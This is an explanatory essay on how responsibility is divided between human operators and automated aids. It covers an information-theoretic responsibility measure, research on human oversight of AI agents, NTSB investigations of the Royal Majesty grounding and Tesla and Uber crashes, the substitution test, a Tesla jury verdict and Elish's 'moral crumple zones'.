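A crossed experiment explains why error rates differ. It doesn't measure how much influence a person has over a decision when an aid is involved. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer proposed a measure of this in 2020, based on information theory. They define a person's causal responsibility as the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know what the automated system contributed:

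responsibility = *H*(*Z* | *A*) / *H*(*Z*).

Here *Z* is the outcome, such as the final prescription decision, and *A* is everything the aid contributes. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a choice between two options with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, it is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

Entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for an outcome that is certain. A doctor who always follows the program has a responsibility of 0, since the program's verdict completely determines the decision. A doctor whose decisions are unrelated to the program's verdicts has a responsibility of 1.

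In the invented record of 1,000 patients, the doctor overruled the program 60 times. Suppose the program calls half of the drugs safe and the doctor overrules both verdicts equally often. Before we know the program's verdict, the doctor's decision is as uncertain as a coin toss, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. Once we know the verdict, the only uncertainty is whether the doctor disagrees, which happens in 6% of cases. This gives *H*(*Z* | *A*) = 0.33 bits and a responsibility of 33%.

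Douer and Meyer also calculate the responsibility of an ideal user, which helps to separate the person's part from the design's. When the record has no note about missing medicines, the best policy is to follow the program every time, so an ideal user would have a responsibility of 0. With the note, an ideal user would overrule the program in 100 cases out of 1,000 and have a responsibility of 47%. The note therefore gives a good doctor something to contribute. If even an ideal user would have almost no responsibility, the hospital has assigned someone to oversee a system without giving them a real part in the decision.

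In experiments published in 2021, Douer and Meyer compared people's behaviour with this ideal. People departed from it mainly when they were poor at the task and had a much better aid. They relied on the aid too little and so took on more responsibility than was best, much like the people who overruled a reliable aid in the coloured-dots experiment.

The measure has serious limits. It counts good and bad influence equally, so a doctor who overrules a random 6% of verdicts has the same 33% responsibility as one who overrules exactly the 6% that are wrong. It also doesn't count agreement. If the program is always right, a doctor who carefully checks and confirms every verdict has a responsibility of 0, the same as a colleague who never looks.

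Douer and Meyer's measure of causal influence is also an average over many decisions, so it can't divide the blame for one wrong prescription. A doctor can have little causal influence and still have a moral duty to look at the chart. A low figure doesn't show whether the doctor defers out of laziness or because the hospital allows eight seconds per prescription.

### Failed oversight as a result of design

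Recent work on AI tends to attribute failed oversight to the conditions people work under. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that effective oversight depends on human factors such as skill and motivation, technical factors such as the interface, and organisational factors such as time and clear responsibilities. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the ability to prevent it.

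In their account, an overseer can intervene only with enough understanding to recognise that action is needed and enough control to take it. This suggests that an investigator can check, before any experiment, whether the overseer had both. If either was missing, more diligence would not have prevented the error.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish people who correct single outputs from people who monitor a system over many cases. A doctor who sees one bad suggestion may reasonably treat it as a fluke, but someone who reviewed 10,000 prescriptions might notice that the program misses every allergy recorded under a brand name. If the hospital hasn't assigned anyone to look for such patterns, individual doctors can't easily make up for that.

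*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the stronger claim that using AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human direction, weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. Users have to pursue their own goals while also judging whether each of the agent's actions is correct and safe. The agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than people can review them, and after enough requests for permission, users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Companies tell users to double-check the results but, the paper argues, provide almost none of the tools needed to do it well.

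Research has documented experienced programmers treating an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. Their experience makes lack of skill an unlikely explanation, but the shortcuts could be a sensible way to save effort when mistakes are easy to fix. To show that the design is at fault, researchers would have to give similar programmers a different design and see whether those programmers catch more of the errors that matter.

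The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose would be good to test in such an experiment. They want developers to add pauses at important points and displays that help users who have lost track of what an agent is doing. They want deployers to train people to recognise fatigue, rotate them between duties and keep them in practice. Researchers could plant the same kinds of mistakes in an agent's work and have each programmer use two interfaces, one that asks permission for every action and one that asks only before actions that are hard to undo. If nearly everyone caught more of the dangerous mistakes with the second interface, that would be strong evidence against the first.

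Mitchell and colleagues place most of the responsibility for the failures on developers and deployers, even though they explain those failures by automation bias, complacency and the loss of situation awareness, the kinds of concepts that Dekker and Hollnagel distrust. So it is possible to use the word "complacency" without blaming the operator, although the word may make such blame easier.

They also describe a possible feedback loop that would make the two parts harder to separate. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and people's interactions with an agent can become training data. If tired users approve bad actions and developers train the next version on those approvals, the users' lapses become part of the design that the next users have to oversee.

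## How accident investigators and courts divide responsibility

Accident investigators have only one crew, one set of equipment and one outcome, so they can't run a crossed experiment. When they write that someone relied too much on automation, they are comparing that person with a standard, though they rarely call it one. In three well-known American investigations, the standard was a person who did the job as its rules required.

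### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

Lee and See use the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of misuse. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995, and about an hour later the cable from its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading without correcting for wind or current, and the autopilot steered by those estimates. The ship drifted 17 miles off course and ran aground near Nantucket the next evening. The error had lasted over 33 hours, longer than the 24 hours Lee and See give.

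The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) lists four probable causes: the officers' over-reliance on the automated bridge, the cruise line's failure to train them properly, deficiencies in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course.

The NTSB judged the officers against what it calls good watchkeeping practices. An officer who followed these would have compared the GPS with Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system that showed the true position at the grounding site. The chief officer identified a buoy by radar alone, and it was probably the wrong one. The second officer told the captain he had seen the next buoy when he had not. He also did nothing when lookouts reported unexpected red lights and, later, blue and white water ahead.

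The design made the fault easy to miss. When the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, it signaled the change with a one-second chirp and some small letters, in a room behind the main console. The installer had not connected an external alarm, and the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to check whether the GPS marked its data as invalid. The officers relied on another alarm, which compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Because both positions now came from dead reckoning with the same instruments, they matched and the alarm did not sound.

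The captain required officers to plot the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the positions from the GPS. Under the checking rule, this check has almost no chance of catching the error (*q* close to 0).

Good watchkeeping is closest to the standard based on the best amount of checking, but the NTSB took it from seafaring tradition instead of calculating it. A rough calculation suggests that a second source was worth checking, though the officers may have thought it unnecessary because the GPS had worked well for three and a half years. If such a silent failure happens once in three and a half years, or about 30,000 hours, the chance of one on a 41-hour voyage is about 1 in 750. If the failure always leads to a grounding that costs $7 million, as this one did, then one comparison with Loran-C before reaching land, with a 90% chance of catching the error, would be worth about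 $8,400 and take a minute or two.

### A Tesla driver who answered the alerts

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit a truck that was turning across its path near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. He was using Autopilot, which controls speed and keeps the car in its lane. Neither he nor the car braked. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) lists the probable causes as the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to over-reliance on automation. It adds that Autopilot's design contributed to the over-reliance.

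The NTSB compared the car driver with someone who watches the road continuously, as drivers using this type of system are supposed to do. The two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other. Tesla also told drivers in its manual to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. During the trip, Autopilot was active for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds, or about 1% of that time.

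That 1% is weak evidence that the driver was inattentive, because a driver can watch the road without touching the wheel. The NTSB concluded that touching the wheel is a poor measure of attention, since a driver can also touch it without looking at the road. The figure shows that the driver disregarded the manual, but his failure to react to the truck is better evidence of inattention.

The car displayed a warning seven times and followed six of those warnings with a chime, and the driver always responded by touching the wheel before the second, louder chime. According to the manual, automatic steering was only for highways with entry and exit ramps, but the software let him use it on a road with ordinary junctions. A driver who learned the rules from the car instead of the manual could have thought he was following them. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the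 conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattention.

Later accounts can make a driver look worse. Kahn and colleagues write that investigations found this driver had been watching a film. The NTSB found no evidence that he was using any device, although damage made the tests on his phone and one laptop inconclusive. The agency could not determine why he was inattentive.

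The federal car-safety regulator examined whether the same systems had performed as designed and found no defect. Carmakers had not designed automatic emergency braking to handle crossing traffic. The NTSB asked a different question, whether another design would have kept the driver more attentive, so both agencies could be right.

The driver in a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, had better reason to distrust Autopilot. It steered his car towards a concrete barrier while he was probably distracted by a phone game, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020). The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* reports that he had told relatives of the same problem at the same place several times before. That experience gave him a cue to when the system was wrong, so he clearly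 over-relied on it by the rational standard.

A year later, a crash in Delray Beach, Florida, closely resembled the one near Williston. This time the NTSB named Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to suitable conditions as a contributing cause. Tesla had also received a warning, since the agency had recommended such limits in 2017.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB's 2019 report gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was looking at her phone. She had looked at it for about a third of the trip. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash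 or make it less severe.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but repeatedly reclassified her. Its developers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. They had also built in a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid braking for false alarms. Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever the test system was driving.

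Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one. It could review recordings of its operators but rarely did, and it had no adequate way to deal with their complacency. The NTSB listed these organisational failings as contributing factors and attributed them to a poor safety culture.

A prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

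### Whether a comparable person would have done the same

The rules of a job may demand more than anyone can manage. Safety investigators allow for this with a rough check called the substitution test, which Neil Johnston proposed in the 1990s and the psychologist James Reason popularized. The investigator imagines replacing the operator with someone of similar training and experience who knows only what the operator knew at the time. If the replacement would probably have made the same error, blaming the operator is inappropriate. Reason also suggested asking the operator's colleagues whether they could be sure they would not have made the same error.

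Like the unaided baseline, this peer standard compares people with other people, but it imagines a colleague with the same aid, screen and workload. Only the person varies, while the design stays the same.

The *Royal Majesty* case was a real version of the test. Three watch officers and the captain all failed to notice the small letters on the GPS receiver, so a fifth officer from the same company might well have missed them too. But most officers presumably would not tell their captain that they had seen a buoy when they hadn't. Under the test, therefore, missing the letters is excusable but falsely reporting the buoy is not. The test can't show whether the screen or the training caused the men to miss the letters, because all four had the same employer and equipment.

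The test can also excuse bad habits. If every doctor on a ward accepts the prescribing program's suggestions without opening the allergy record, any replacement from that ward would do the same. The individual doctor may deserve no special blame, but the ward still checks too little, and its managers are responsible for that.

Another weakness is that investigators already know the outcome. The red lights the lookouts reported seem an obvious warning to anyone who knows the ship was near Nantucket. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, people considered whether a city should have paid for a precaution against flooding. Three quarters of those who didn't know the outcome thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who learned that a flood had happened found the city negligent for reaching the same conclusion.

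An investigator could reduce this hindsight bias by testing real colleagues instead of imagining what a colleague would have done. For example, a hospital could give 20 doctors the penicillin case, mixed in with ordinary cases, without revealing that anything went wrong. If 14 of them accepted the suggestion, the error rate would be about 70%, give or take 10 percentage points, and it would be hard to single out the original doctor for blame.

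### Trained crews under different rules and designs

Training doesn't remove the influence of organisation and design. Kahn and colleagues compare two American air-defence systems with similar functions, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both can identify incoming threats and fire at them without human action, or let people make the decisions.

The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics faulted the Army's training for emphasising rote drills over judgment. In Iraq in 2003, the Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which involved coalition aircraft and killed three people. In some of the incidents, an operator had to approve the attack and did so. By the substitution test, another operator with the same training might well have approved it too.

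The Navy gives people a larger role in identifying aircraft, and its training warns that AEGIS equipment can fail. But in 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* under-relied on AEGIS and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, while the crew, who were also fighting Iranian ships, reported a descending military one.

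These cases show that either policy can end in disaster, but not which is safer. Kahn and colleagues don't say how many decisions each system's crews made, so we can't compare error rates. Patriot crews may also have far less time when facing a ballistic missile. And the Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, so it can't show what the *Vincennes* crew had learned three years earlier.

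Airbus and Boeing also give trained crews different amounts of control. Airbus sets hard limits that stop a pilot from flying the aircraft in dangerous ways. Boeing sets soft limits, which the pilot can override after a warning. Kahn and colleagues regard both approaches as safe when manufacturers apply them consistently and explain them to pilots.

They argue that Boeing failed to do this when it added software called MCAS to the 737 Max. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing had judged the danger by assuming how pilots would respond to the software, but the crews on those flights, and on a third that narrowly avoided crashing, responded differently. This is good evidence of a design problem but a poor example of automation bias, because the pilots had trouble controlling the software rather than trusting it too much.

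### How a jury divided the fault

The NTSB can list several causes without deciding how much each one matters. It does not assign fault, and US law bars its reports as evidence in damages claims. In those claims, a jury may have to assign each party a percentage of the fault.

In April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while looking for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside, killing her and severely injuring him. Angulo and Benavides's family settled with McGee and also sued Tesla. In August 2025, a federal jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla (Washington Legal Foundation, *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026).

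The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. CBT News reports that the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. Only Tesla's share of the losses, 18% of that total, depends on the division of fault. For the punitive damages, the jury had to consider whether Tesla showed conscious disregard or indifference to people's safety (Hanson Bridgett, 2025). The total award therefore doesn't measure how much the design contributed to the crash.

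The percentages don't measure how much of the crash each failing caused. If an attentive driver would have avoided the crash, and so would a car that kept him attentive or stopped in time, then both failings were necessary and neither caused exactly a third of it. The jury had to judge how far McGee fell short of a careful driver and how far Tesla fell short of a careful manufacturer. Unlike the variance shares in a crossed experiment, these percentages aren't calculated from a formula, and another jury could reasonably choose different ones.

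In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the $243 million verdict against Tesla (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In November 2026, it argued that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The appeal was still pending that month.

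The two sides are partly arguing about reference standards. Angulo and Benavides's estate say the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). If Tesla did mislead him, it was responsible for his false belief, and some of his reliance was reasonable given that belief, though looking for a phone at 62 mph still wouldn't be.

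The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, opposes any legal duty to add safety features that are not standard in the industry. This is a substitution test for manufacturers, which compares a carmaker's choices with what a comparable carmaker would have done. It has the same weakness as the test for doctors, because an entire industry can leave out a feature that would be worth its cost.

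### Operators who absorb the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people tend to blame the nearest human operator for failures of systems the operator barely controls. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Automation takes over much of the control, but by law and by habit, people still assign responsibility as if the human had all of it.

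One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots then put the aircraft into a stall and failed to recover, even though a stall warning was sounding. Kahn and colleagues describe so many other alerts that the pilots would have struggled to understand what was happening, which makes them harder to blame. Kahn and colleagues also report concern that automation had eroded pilots' skills.

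The UK Post Office scandal is an even clearer example of misplaced blame. Kahn and colleagues report that 736 people who ran local post offices were wrongly prosecuted because of errors in an accounting system. Their accusers, not they, had over-relied on the system by accepting its output despite substantial evidence against it.

The Tempe crash fits Elish's argument less well. The operator was the only person to face criminal punishment, although she didn't write the software, remove the second crew member or disable the emergency braking. The usual reply is that she controlled where she looked. Watching the road was her main duty, and she could have put her phone away without understanding the software. On this view, operators who ignore a clear duty they could have performed are still responsible, however badly others behaved.

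Blaming the operator doesn't excuse Uber. A jury's percentages have to add up to 100, so more fault for the operator means less for the company, but moral responsibility doesn't have to be divided this way. Uber could be fully responsible for failing to supervise its operators, and the operator could also be fully responsible for looking at her phone.

An operator's defence also depends on whether the duty was realistic. The NTSB acknowledges that people are poor at passively monitoring automation, so almost everyone will break a rule that requires perfect attention for hours. An operator whose mind wandered for five seconds after an uneventful hour could plausibly argue that anyone's would have. That defence is much weaker for someone who spent a third of the trip looking at a phone.
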